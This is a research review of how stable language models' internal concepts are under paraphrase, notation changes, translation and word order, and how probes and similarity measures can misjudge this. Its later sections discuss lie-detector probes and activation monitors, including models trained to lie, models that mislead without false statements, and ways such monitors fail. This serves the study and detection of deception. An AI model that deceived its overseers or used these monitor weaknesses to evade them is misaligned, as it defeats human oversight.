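A word problem about cutting boards can give their length in metres or centimetres, and their number as "11" or "eleven". In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) gave problems like this to Mistral Small 4, an open-weight model with 119 billion parameters. The model answered 99.7% correctly when a number was written as a word, but only 69.9% when the quantities were given in smaller units. Whether a researcher would call its handling of quantities stable therefore depends on which of these changes they tested.

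The positions described so far rest on different changes of input. The case for shared codes relies mostly on translations and fluent paraphrases, while the case that representations follow the wording relies on typos, stray punctuation and lexical distractors. The work on concept vectors compares question formats, and the region view adds changes of context. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about which changes are a fair test of whether a model holds a concept.

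### Three questions to ask about a change

An unstable representation is evidence against a model holding a concept only if the change of input keeps the meaning, removes no information the model needs, and would not confuse a competent person.

| Change | Is the meaning kept? | Is information lost? | Would a competent person be unaffected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | Usually, but "Iran" can become "Iraq" | Sometimes | Yes for one or two, perhaps not for five in a short sentence |
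| Paraphrase | Roughly, though emphasis and implication can change | Not if the writer is careful | Usually |
| Word order | Yes if inverted, no if two nouns change places | Yes if the words are shuffled | Yes if inverted |
| Translation | Mostly, if the words have equivalents | Sometimes | Only someone fluent in both languages |
| Answer format | Yes, but the task changes | No | Mostly, though a list of options makes guessing easier |
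| Mathematical notation | Exactly, if the conversion is exact | No | Only if the new form needs no extra calculation |

No type of change does well on all three questions in every case. Changes of notation are the only type that can be proved to preserve meaning, but they can also make a problem much harder.

Even a careful paraphrase can change what a sentence implies. "It is the cup that is on the table" is true in the same situations as "The cup is on the table", but it suggests that someone thought something else was there. A model that predicts text should represent the two sentences somewhat differently, because "not the plate" is likely to follow only the first. Changing a sentence from active to passive can even change the facts it describes. "Every guest used one cup" suggests a cup each, while "One cup was used by every guest" suggests that they shared.

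Automatic checks do not reliably catch such problems. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 produce five kinds of paraphrase: new prepositions, synonyms, a change between active and passive, a more formal style, and African American English. People judged whether 4,452 of these paraphrases followed the instructions, kept the meaning and sounded natural. The researchers then built an automatic filter for the same criteria. People agreed with the filter on 89% of the preposition changes it accepted, 67% of the synonym changes and 43% of the changes between active and passive. When asked to switch between active and passive, the language models often left the voice as it was, swapped in synonyms or deleted content.

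The filter measured meaning partly by the similarity of sentence embeddings. Rizwan and colleagues found that even strong embedding models perform poorly when only a relation changes, so such a filter might accept "The table is on the cup" as a paraphrase of "The cup is on the table".

### Exam questions in new words

In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (NeurIPS workshop, 2025), Navarro Carranza tested two 7-billion-parameter models on about 600 multiple-choice school science questions. Each model answered the original questions and then the other model's rewordings, with the answer options unchanged. Qwen 2.5's accuracy fell from 90% to 84% on the easier questions and from 89% to 83% on the harder ones. Mistral's fell from 84% to 74% and from 75% to 69%.

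The automatic checks required each new version to be non-empty, long enough and different from the original, but did not test its meaning. Navarro Carranza read paraphrases and found that some added or left out information. If a model could only guess among four options when a question was badly paraphrased, bad paraphrases of about 9% of the questions would explain a fall in accuracy from 90% to 84%. Navarro Carranza does not report how many paraphrases were bad, so the drop could come largely from them.

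Memorisation may also cause a drop in scores on paraphrased questions, because a model that saw the original question in training has an unfair advantage on it. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) provides some evidence for this. On the original MMLU questions, 28 of 34 models scored above the typical range of their scores on paraphrased versions, five scored within it and one scored below it. Fewer models tended to do better on the original wording of newer benchmarks, which have had less time to enter training data. If memorisation is the cause, the paraphrased score is the better estimate of what the model knows, and the drop is little evidence about whether its concepts are stable.

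The wording of the answer options also affects scores. Many tests score a model by the probability it assigns to each option, so an awkwardly worded correct answer can lose to a smoothly worded wrong one. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) instead gives each option the score of its best paraphrase. With ordinary scoring, the results of four open-weight models with 70 to 120 billion parameters differed by 3.0 to 7.3 points between English and Spanish on a set of science questions. The new scoring narrowed these gaps, typically by lowering the score in the better language and raising it in the worse one, which indicates that part of the original difference came from how the options were phrased.

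### One quantity in several notations

Atta-Duncan avoids doubtful paraphrases by generating each problem from a small program with an exact answer. Each of the 3,600 problems has two to four versions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers under corrected scoring. The column for the usual form covers all the problems, and each column for a change covers the 1,000 problems that the change applies to.

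| Model | Usual form | Scientific notation | Smaller units | Fractions | Percentages | Number words | Every version right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.3 | 98.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 98.8 | 100 | 96.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (4-bit) | 99.5 | 90.2 | 99.7 | 92.8 | 97.7 | 100 | 94.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (8-bit) | 99.5 | 88.6 | 99.9 | 91.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 93.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.6 | 98.8 | 97.1 | 99.5 | 98.7 | 100 | 98.1 |
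| Mistral Small 4 | 96.9 | 99.6 | 69.9 | 87.4 | 91.4 | 99.7 | 84.8 |

The apparent collapse in reasoning came almost entirely from how answers were collected and scored. Before the correction, Mistral scored 0.5% on scientific notation because the scoring program accepted "1.494e4" but rejected "1.494 x 10^4", and the instructions had not told the models which to use. Most of the larger Qwen model's remaining deficit came from replies that reached the length limit. Without them, its two versions were right 98.6% and 99.6% of the time.

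Mistral does have trouble converting units. Asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards of 330 centimetres, it multiplied correctly to get 3,630 centimetres and then answered "3630 meters". Of its 301 wrong answers on such problems, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. Converting units is an extra step, but a competent person would notice that 11 boards could not be more than three kilometres long. However, the errors were concentrated in two of the four kinds of problem, where accuracy was 44% and 61%, compared with 98% and 94% in the other two. The result is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the concept of a metre.

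### One geometry problem in three forms

Jawandhia, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry*, made a larger change. They wrote 158 school problems in Euclidean form (a description of the shapes), as coordinates and as vectors. A language model drafted the versions and mathematicians checked them. The researchers tested eleven models and calculated two scores for each:

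Invariance@3 = share of problems answered correctly in all three forms

Consistency@3 = share of problems given the same answer, right or wrong, in all three forms

The table gives percentages for six of the models.

| Model | Euclidean | Coordinates | Vectors | Invariance@3 | Consistency@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77 | 78 | 72 | 66.5 | 78.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 | 53 | 46 | 40.1 | 63.1 |
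| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 | 56 | 45 | 39.2 | 49.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56 | 54 | 49 | 46.2 | 81.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32 | 21 | 23 | 12.0 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 14 | 13 | 4.4 | 10.1 |

Invariance@3 cannot exceed the model's accuracy on its worst form, so a low value may only mean that the problems were too hard. Claude Haiku solved 46% of the vector problems, and when it solved one, it also solved the other two forms nearly nine times out of ten. Llama solved 13%, but only a third of those in every form, which is a clearer sign of fragility.

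The difference between the two scores is the share of problems for which the model gives the same wrong answer in all three forms. For GPT-5.2 this is 35%, which is surprisingly high for school geometry. Some of that 35% may come from the scoring, since the researchers had to review 15% to 20% of all answers by hand.

The vector form also requires more work. The area of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 takes one line in Euclidean form (½ × 5 × 12 = 30). With vectors, the solver must subtract coordinates, compute a cross product and find its length. The form of the problem still made a significant difference in eight of the eleven models after the researchers controlled for its length and number of symbols, but neither control measures the number of steps in the solution. The researchers also did not test people, who would probably make more mistakes with vectors too.

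Jawandhia and colleagues then told six of the models to rewrite each problem in Euclidean form before solving it. Gemini's accuracy on the vector problems rose from 45% to 97%, which they take as evidence that the model could solve the problems but was sensitive to their form. But if form were the only obstacle, accuracy should have risen only to about 58%, Gemini's score on the Euclidean problems. Claude Haiku's score on the Euclidean problems also rose, from 60% to at least 94%, even though those problems needed no conversion. The new procedure must have helped in some other way, perhaps by giving the models a second pass at each problem.

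### What answers add to internal measurements

Output tests show whether the model as a whole gives equivalent inputs the same answer, and they work on closed models such as GPT-5.2. They can also expose failures that occur even when the internal representation is stable. In the apple-counting experiment, a probe could read the right count from models that gave the wrong one.

If a model solves the Euclidean triangle but fails on the vectors, it may have failed to recognise the same triangle or made a mistake in the arithmetic. To find out which, a researcher could train a probe to read the triangle's side lengths from the model's activations on the Euclidean version, then apply it to the vector version. If the probe still worked, an arithmetic mistake would be more likely. Correct answers to both versions would not show that the model uses the same code for each, because it could also answer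 perfectly with the flipped code.

### Models that are too invariant

A network that represented every input the same way would pass every test of invariance, and research on images found that real networks can come surprisingly close to this. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call a change to an image *semantic* if it alters the label a person would give and *nuisance* if it does not. A network is excessively invariant when its output stays the same after a semantic change.

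Researchers built an image classifier that can run backwards, from its final layer to a picture. Some of the numbers in that layer are the scores for the 1,000 categories, and the rest hold everything else about the image. The researchers combined the category scores of one picture with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The new image looked like the second picture but had exactly the category scores of the first. By adjusting images step by step, they also got a standard network to give matching scores to images that look different. They attribute this failure to training, which rewards a classifier for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using the rest of the evidence.

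Training a model to ignore small changes can make this worse. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied a handwritten-digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct original label on 87% of test images, however anyone altered the pixels within a set limit. The researchers altered digits by hand within that limit, often until people saw a different digit. The classifier's answers then matched people's labels only 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would, because it kept giving the original label when the right answer had changed.

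The same can happen with text. Changing "The cup is on the table" to "The table is on the cup" replaces two words and reverses the meaning, while "On the table stands the cup" changes more of the sentence but keeps the meaning. A model trained to ignore any replacement of two words would also ignore the reversal. Tramèr and colleagues prove that, in general, constructing a distance measure that avoids this problem is as hard as the classification task itself. If a measure always placed inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes, anyone could classify a new input by finding its nearest labelled example. Counting changed words therefore cannot establish that a paraphrase kept the meaning, so someone has to read it.

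Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, studied invariance without choosing the input changes in advance. They started from random noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations as a natural image at some stage of a network, and called the result a model metamer. People should recognise the object in a metamer if the network has the same invariances as they do. People did fairly well with metamers from early stages, but with those from late stages their accuracy on a choice of 16 categories fell close to chance for all ten vision models. Two speech-recognition models gave a similar result. Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too, which means many of the invariances were specific to one model.

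*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method to networks that process graphs. The method is harder to use on language models because words cannot change by tiny amounts, so most work on text edits sentences instead. According to the abstract of a 2021 study by Gupta and colleagues, quoted in *Did AI get more negative recently?* (2022), BERT-family models trained on sentences with randomly shuffled words performed close to the best models of the time. Either the models were ignoring word order or the tests did not require it.

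Newer studies test both changes that preserve meaning and changes that alter it. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores how well a caption fits an image. It reports the average change in this score under paraphrase and how often the true caption scores higher than one with a false object, colour or number. In *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026), rewordings that preserved meaning sometimes changed a language model's internal geometry more than edits that altered meaning. The paper concludes that its edits do not isolate meaning, because those that changed the content also changed the surface form.

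### Separating meaning from form in a score

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proposes a way around that problem. One network writes an English account of a language model's activations, and a second network reconstructs the activations from that account. Each account's score is the cosine similarity between the reconstructed and real activations. Denamganaï compared each account with versions altered to include one false claim, for instance by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original scored higher only 60% of the time, with a standard error of 7 points, where chance is 50%.

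Another model had written the rivals, so unfamiliar wording might have affected their scores. To limit this possibility, Denamganaï supposes that the score of a text *x* is the sum of a response to its meaning and a response to its form:

score(*x*) = *g*(meaning of *x*) + *e*(*x*), with |*e*(*x*)| ≤ ε.

Two paraphrases have the same *g*, so any difference between their scores must come from *e*. For two texts *x* and *y* with different meanings,

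score(*x*) − score(*y*) = [*g*(meaning of *x*) − *g*(meaning of *y*)] + [*e*(*x*) − *e*(*y*)],

and the second bracket lies between −2ε and 2ε. If form can change a score by at most 0.02 and reversing the roles in a sentence changes it by 0.10, the change of meaning accounts for at least 0.08. Denamganaï presents the argument as part of an unproved conjecture, and says that its difficulty lies in assuming that the two responses simply add.

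Half of all paraphrases moved the rebuilt activations by no more than about 2% of the distance to an account of a different conversation. Shuffling the words moved them by 15% of that distance. Even the small effect of paraphrasing was larger than the effect of changing the meaning. A light paraphrase increased the angle between the rebuilt and real activations by 1.78 degrees on average, while a false claim increased it by only 0.06 degrees. Form could therefore contribute about 30 times the effect to be explained, so we can learn almost nothing about the rival explanations from the bound alone. A typical paraphrase is also the wrong basis for a bound, because 5% of the paraphrases moved the activations by more than a quarter of the distance to another conversation's account.

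Denamganaï replies that the rivals keep 96% to 98% of the original words, so form should matter much less for them. This assumes that the effect of form grows in proportion to the number of changed words, which, by the paper's own account, its data only partly support. A direct control is more convincing evidence. When one word was replaced mechanically, with no attempt to make a claim false, the original beat the altered version 48% to 51% of the time. When the change made the claim false, the original won 60% of the time, which suggests a weak response to meaning, although the margins of error overlap.

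Additivity fails when the effect of wording depends on the meaning. An experimenter can check for this by crossing two meanings with two wordings and calculating

score(cup on top, usual) − score(cup on top, inverted) − score(table on top, usual) + score(table on top, inverted).

The result is 0 if meaning and word order contribute separately. With the first activation as the score, the result is 0 for the stretched code and 4 for the flipped code. Both meanings have the same average in the flipped code, so the additive analysis would attribute everything to form.

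Probabilities cause a similar problem because they cannot go above 1. A rewording that lowers the log-odds of an answer by 1 reduces a probability of 0.99 to 0.97, but a probability of 0.50 to 0.27. Results from paraphrasing easy statements would therefore understate how much wording affects difficult ones. Scoring answers by log-odds removes this distortion.

### A common set of changes

Studies would be easier to compare if they applied the same kinds of change to the same items, and paired each change that should preserve the concept with one of similar size that should alter it.

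| Should make no difference | Should make a difference | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent paraphrase | One changed word, or exchanged roles | People judge meaning, emphasis and implication |
| Inverted word order | The same inversion with the nouns exchanged | People can answer questions about both |
| Translation by a fluent speaker | Translation of the sentence with the changed meaning | Bilingual readers agree on what each says |
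| New answer format | The same format with a different right answer | Unreadable replies are counted separately from wrong ones |
| Exact change of notation | The same notation with a different quantity | The new form needs no more steps, or people do equally well on it |

Typos and shuffled words belong in a separate group, with people's accuracy on the same damaged text as the baseline. Changes of conversational context should also be separate, since they may change what the model ought to represent. Results for each kind of change should be reported separately, because an average over number words and units would have hidden Mistral's errors. The share of items the model gets right in every version is also useful, provided it is reported with the accuracy for each version.

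A minimal set for the cup and the table would have eight sentences, with each of the two meanings expressed in both word orders and in two languages. Every wording would then occur with every meaning, so an experimenter could use the same sentences to measure distances, to train a probe on one wording and test it on the others, and to check for additivity. A real study would need many such sets with different objects and relations, preferably unpublished so that the models could not have memorised them.

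## Whether instability lies in the model or in the measuring method

A probe can fail after a fair change of input even if the model's representation is stable. Suppose a probe learns to read which object is on top from sentences in the usual word order, then fails on careful paraphrases. The model may represent the scene differently in the new wording. Or it may represent the scene the same way, and the probe may have learned some other feature that happened to accompany the object's position in the training sentences. The failure counts against the claim that the model holds the concept only if the model's representation changed.

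### Transferring a probe or training a new one

An experimenter can apply the old probe unchanged to reworded sentences, which shows whether the information is still in the same form, or train a new probe on them, which shows whether it is still easy to read. Haller and colleagues trained new probes for each kind of alteration, but most studies of truth probes reuse old ones, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

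The flipped code, (*cf*, 3*f*), passes one test and fails the other. The table compares it with two similar codes. One is the flipped code with a small stable activation, 0.1*c*, added. The other is a split code, which puts the meaning in one activation for the usual word order and in another for the inverted order.

| Code | Usual order | Inverted order | Old probe, transferred | New probe | One probe trained on both orders |
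|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped | (*c*, 3) | (−*c*, −3) | 0% | 100% | 75% at best |
| Flipped, with a stable activation | (*c*, 3, 0.1*c*) | (−*c*, −3, 0.1*c*) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Split | (*c*, 0) | (0, *c*) | 50% | 100% | 100% |

A new probe succeeds on all three codes, so its success does not show that the model has a common code. If it fails, the information may be missing from the model, stored at another layer or token, or encoded in a form that a linear probe can't read. A reversed code gives transfer accuracy well below chance, whereas accuracy at chance suggests separate codes or information that has disappeared.

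A probe trained on both word orders detects the stable activation, but it also succeeds on the split code by adding two unrelated activations. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter has to test the probe on a third wording. The probe would still work there if the activation were stable, but the split code would presumably use yet another activation, and the probe would do no better than chance.

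### Negated statements

Negation is a simple test of transfer. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained small neural networks to recognise true statements from the activations of LLaMA 30b, a model with 33 billion parameters and 60 layers. They trained the networks on statements about subjects such as animals and cities, then tested them on a subject they had left out and on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives accuracy in percent.

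| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Negated facts, no negations in training | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Negated facts, negated company statements in training | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Negated company statements, no negations in training | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Negated company statements, negated facts in training | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

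A probe that ignored the word "not" would be wrong about a negated fact whenever it was right about the original, so it would be about 18% accurate on negated facts. The actual accuracy of 37% to 41% is between that and guessing.

Adding other negated sentences to the training data helped only a little, and Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned something that only correlates with truth. But the 550 negated company statements made up only about 3% of the training data, which also contained the affirmative version of every negated fact in the test, with the opposite label. A probe trained to label "The earth orbits the sun" as true would tend to label its negation as true too, because the two sentences share most of their words. This training could have produced a poor probe even if the model had a stable representation of truth.

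Haller and colleagues' new probes still worked on negated sentences, so the information survives negation, at least in newer models. *Truth is Universal* proposes a classifier to address such failures and reports 94% accuracy on simple true and false statements. If one classifier can separate true from false in both affirmative and negated statements, then the flipped code with a stable activation describes these models better than the plain flipped code does, and most of the failure on negation comes from the probes' training.

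### Correct answers on different tasks

Transferring a probe between tasks is harder. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B answer questions from seven datasets, and another language model judged the answers. For each dataset, the researchers trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of each answer to tell right answers from wrong ones. The probes transferred among three sets of general knowledge questions, but not well between those sets and biology questions or mathematical word problems. The researchers conclude that models probably represent truth in several incompatible ways.

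Part of their evidence is that most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, which they call near-orthogonal. But two random directions in Qwen's 3,584-dimensional activation space would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 would suggest that the probes had much in common. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports lower cosines in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. No pair of directions from its three question sets had a cosine above 0.31, and in Llama 3.1 8B none exceeded 0.10 in magnitude.

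Even low cosines can come from the method. In the code (*c*, *c*), which records the meaning twice, one probe could read only the first activation and another only the second. Their cosine would be 0, yet both would always be right. The problem is worse for sparse probes, which use as few activations as possible. Azizian and colleagues found that most pairs of sparse probes shared less than 15% of their activations, but this could happen if many activations were equivalent and each probe picked a different few.

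Small samples also lower the cosine. Suppose researchers find a direction by subtracting the average activations for wrong answers from the average for right answers. If the model uses exactly the same direction in two tasks, the expected cosine between the two estimates is roughly

δ² / (δ² + 2*V*/*n*),

where δ is the true distance between the averages, *V* is the variance among answers of the same kind, summed over all activations, and *n* is the number of right answers and of wrong answers in each task. If δ² is 1% of *V*, the cosine is about 0.33 with 100 answers of each kind and 0.83 with 1,000. Researchers can measure this effect by splitting one dataset in half and comparing the directions from the two halves. If those have a cosine of only 0.33, a cosine of 0.3 between datasets is no sign that the code differs.

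The loss of accuracy on new tasks is better evidence than the cosines, since redundant activations would not cause it. The cosines account for only about 35% of its variation. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, it did much worse than a probe trained on the seventh. When they trained a probe on all seven, it did only slightly worse than the specialised ones. A split code would produce both results, because one plane can serve every task it was fitted to without capturing anything the tasks share.

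Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. In Llama 2 7B, a probe trained on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on that dataset but 54% accurate on eight others, where asking the model directly gave 63%. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy to about 70% on kinds of task absent from the training data. The researchers take this improvement as support for a universal plane that separates true from false.

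The two studies may not conflict, because they compare a mixed probe with different baselines. Azizian and colleagues use a probe trained on the target task, while Liu and colleagues use one trained on a single other dataset. A mixed probe could easily do worse than the first and better than the second. Liu and colleagues also use many more datasets, and draw on attention heads from several layers instead of the activations at one layer.

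The two studies also took their wrong answers from different sources. Liu and colleagues mostly used wrong options from multiple-choice questions and false answers written by GPT models, whereas Azizian and colleagues used the tested models' own mistakes. A model may represent its own mistaken answer as true. If so, a probe for correct answers could fail even though the way the model represents an answer as true never changes.

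### Assumptions built into truth probes

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tested truth probes on 16 open models. Common methods did not find a reliable truth direction that transferred, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model. The paper attributes these failures to three assumptions, each of which could make a stable model look unstable.

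Probes learn from labels that record what is true in the world, which may not be what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau has no basis for representing it as false.

Most probes also have only two categories, so they have to classify a statement about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", as true or false even if the model represents it as neither. If a typo makes a city's name unrecognisable, a sensible shift from "true" to "unknown" would look like a breakdown in the model's representation of truth.

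Most probes read only the last token, usually the full stop. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", the statement becomes true or false at "Latvia", and the model may not carry that information to the full stop.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe examines every token and has separate classifiers for "true", "false" and "neither". Using it, they find that the models represent truth and falsehood asymmetrically and have a distinct signal for "neither".

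### Probes for lies

Recent work on deception finds similar failures. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Two were probes on activations, one used output probabilities, and one was a language model that read the reasoning a model wrote before answering. When prompts induced the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models.

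Cooney then tried the detectors on 13 models that had learned in training to say the opposite of what they believed. The probes and the detector based on output probabilities did much worse. Only the detector that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. Cooney notes that this is partly because he had used the same kind of reasoning to verify what the models believed.

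The training may have changed how these models represent truth. Or the probes may have learned to detect pressure to lie in the prompt, which is missing when a model has been trained to lie without it. Training a new probe on some of a model's lies and testing it on others would show whether the information is still there.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight existing probes on 8,916 answers from three models that were playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. If the incorrect answers come from a conspiracy theorist and the correct ones from an ordinary assistant, a probe can do well just by recognising the conspiracy theorist, which doesn't work when the same character gives both.

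### How the choice of layer, token or measure can reverse a verdict

In Levinstein and Herrmann's results on negated company statements, accuracy depended on the layer. It was 43% at layer 52, which hints at a partly reversed code, and 56% at the last layer, slightly better than guessing. Haller and colleagues kept the layer that was best for the original text, which can make a model look more fragile than it is. Choosing the best layer again for each wording can overstate robustness, because with enough layers one will do well by luck.

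The choice between the last token and an average can also decide the result. Consider a program that represents each token only by its word, with no information about meaning, and give it these sentences:

- The cup is on the table.
- The cup stands on the table.
- The table is on the cup.

If we ignore the full stops and compare last tokens, the sentences about a cup on a table match exactly because both end in "table", so the program seems to group them by meaning. If we average over all tokens, "The cup is on the table" matches "The table is on the cup" exactly because they contain the same words, and the program fails. The opposite can also happen, as in Rizwan and colleagues' triplet about Justin Fleming. Real models mix information between tokens, which weakens these effects but does not necessarily remove them.

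Cosine similarity is sensitive to anything that all sentences share. Suppose we add a constant activation of 10 to the flipped code. The two wordings of "cup on top" become (1, 3, 10) and (−1, −3, 10), with a cosine of 0.82, which looks stable. Subtracting the average over all four sentences removes the constant, and the cosine falls to −1.

### The conflict over the middle layers

Findings about the middle layers of language models conflict. Dumas and colleagues could separate concept from language in the middle layers of Llama 2, and Lindsey and colleagues found shared features mainly in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. But success on Rizwan and colleagues' triplet test often dipped at about the same depth.

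One reason could be that Lindsey and colleagues compared translations with unrelated paragraphs, while Rizwan and colleagues compared paraphrases with distractors that shared most of their words. Suppose a sentence lies at a distance of 3 from its paraphrase or translation, 2 from a distractor and 10 from an unrelated sentence. It would pass the test against unrelated text but fail the triplet test against the distractor at the same layer.

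The studies also measured different things. Patching, unlike the triplet test, does not require paraphrases to lie close together. Dumas and colleagues patched single tokens, whereas Rizwan and colleagues found the dip when averaging over all tokens. If a model concentrates a phrase's meaning in a few tokens at this stage, averaging would dilute it.

The models themselves may also differ. Yuan and Su's RSA score for concept peaked much earlier in Mistral than in one of the Qwen models, so the same relative depth may not correspond to the same stage of processing in both.

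These differences probably don't explain the whole dip, because a probe for word senses also did worse in the middle layers of two Gemma models. Some information about meaning may really be harder to read at that depth in those models. Running all the tests on the same model and sentences would help show whether the dip comes from the model or the measure. It would mostly reflect the measure if a probe still transferred between languages at the layers where the triplet score dipped, and more likely the model if transfer dipped too.

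### What the Shesha measure can detect

Researchers often compare two representations using **centred kernel alignment** (CKA). Like RSA, it compares one table of similarities between all pairs of inputs with another. Rotating the activations does not change these similarities, so CKA cannot detect a rotation. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, proposes a measure called Shesha that can. It works as follows:

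1. Randomly split the activations at one layer into two halves, *A* and *B*.
2. For each half, calculate the cosine distance between every pair of inputs.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the two tables of distances.
4. Repeat this for 30 random splits and take the average.

Shesha is the average of ρ(*D*_A, *D*_B) over the splits, where *D*_A and *D*_B are the tables of distances and ρ is the rank correlation. A score near 1 means that the two halves of the activations give nearly the same ranking of which inputs are most alike.

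Rotating the code (*c*, *c*) by 45 degrees gives (1.41*c*, 0). The two meanings are still 2.83 apart, so a measure based on distances does not change. But the second activation, which used to reveal the meaning, is now always 0. In a larger example, Raju rotated a representation so that each activation captured a separate pattern of variation. Shesha fell from 0.903 to nearly 0, while CKA stayed at 1. Such changes matter to anyone who uses only some of the activations, for example with a sparse probe.

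In January 2026, Raju also claimed that Shesha detects structural drift nearly twice as sensitively as CKA. In the main text of the later version, Raju drops this claim and writes instead that the two measures answer different questions and that neither is necessarily more complete.

*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) provides the evidence for the claim. It compares 23 language models before and after instruction tuning, and reports an average change of 25.1% by Shesha and 12.9% by CKA. Shesha's sensitivity to rotation can't explain the larger number, because for this comparison Raju correlated each model's full table of distances before tuning with its table after tuning, a form of RSA that rotation does not affect. The two percentages are also on different scales. When Raju added noise to 26 sentence-embedding models, both measures tracked the loss of accuracy about equally well, with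 correlations of 0.927 for Shesha and 0.937 for CKA.

Shesha also does not directly measure stability under rewording, because it splits the activations rather than the inputs. If a model copied the flipped code into hundreds of activations, any random half would give nearly the same distances and Shesha would be close to 1, even though a probe would not transfer between word orders. Shuffling the order of the activations changes neither Shesha nor CKA, but it would break any existing probe. In 170 image models, Raju found no consistent relationship between Shesha and robustness to corrupted pictures.

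### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is another source of instability, because it is a separate network with its own errors. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that small changes to an input could alter the concepts an autoencoder detected while hardly changing the language model's own activations. In such cases the instability lies mainly in the measuring tool. But the researchers chose the changes to have this effect, so the result does not show how often an ordinary paraphrase would do the same.

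A feature typically has to exceed a threshold to count as active, which is one possible cause of the instability. If the threshold is 1 and a paraphrase lowers the signal from 1.05 to 0.95, the feature disappears even though the signal fell by less than 10%. One feature can also become active in place of another with a similar meaning. Both effects would reduce the overlap that Lindsey and colleagues measured between translations, so the true overlap could be higher than their figures.

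An experimenter can check for this by measuring the activations along the feature's direction before the threshold applies. If that signal barely changes when the feature switches off, the instability comes from the autoencoder. If the signal drops sharply, the model's representation has changed, at least along that direction.

### What this means for monitors

A monitor that reads truth from activations is usually a probe trained on one kind of input and used on another. It can fail because the model represents truth differently in the new inputs, or because the probe was poor from the start. Better training data for the probe can fix only the second problem, because it doesn't change the model.

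Azizian and colleagues wanted probes that would accept no more than 30% of wrong answers on a task not used to train them. Ordinary probes accepted 34% on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. The most cautious way of setting the threshold cut that average to 9%, but it also cut the share of correct answers accepted from 52% to 24%. Moving the threshold could not correct for a direction that ranked the answers badly.

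Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, although a summary of *Did you lie?* suggests they may still be useful alongside other tools. Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception, because a model can mislead without saying anything false. Berger (2026) tested three open models in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* and found that some could do this reliably.

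Developers can at least test how far a probe transfers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a design in which auditors train a probe on one kind of lie and also score it on others. The design counts a false answer as a lie only if the model was instructed to deceive and otherwise answers correctly, which helps exclude honest mistakes.

Another basic control is to repeat the measurement, which researchers have done with image networks. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018), Kim and colleagues trained a classifier for a visual concept such as stripes many times, each time against different random pictures, and disregarded concepts whose influence was inconsistent across runs. The table lists controls that would help to distinguish a change in the model from a fault in the method.

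| Control | If the model's code has changed | If the method is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Train one probe on several wordings and test it on another | It still fails | It works |
| Train two probes on separate halves of the original data | They agree with each other much better than with a probe for the new wording | They agree with each other poorly too |
| Reset only the threshold, using a few labelled examples | The probe still fails | It recovers |
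| Test every layer and several tokens | No probe transfers at any of them | A probe transfers at some of them |
| Steer along the original direction in the new wording | The effect disappears or reverses | The answer changes as it did before |

Steering is the most direct of these controls because it does not depend on how well a probe classifies sentences. If steering the model along the "cup on top" direction has the same effect on its answers in both word orders, the later layers use that direction in the same way for both.
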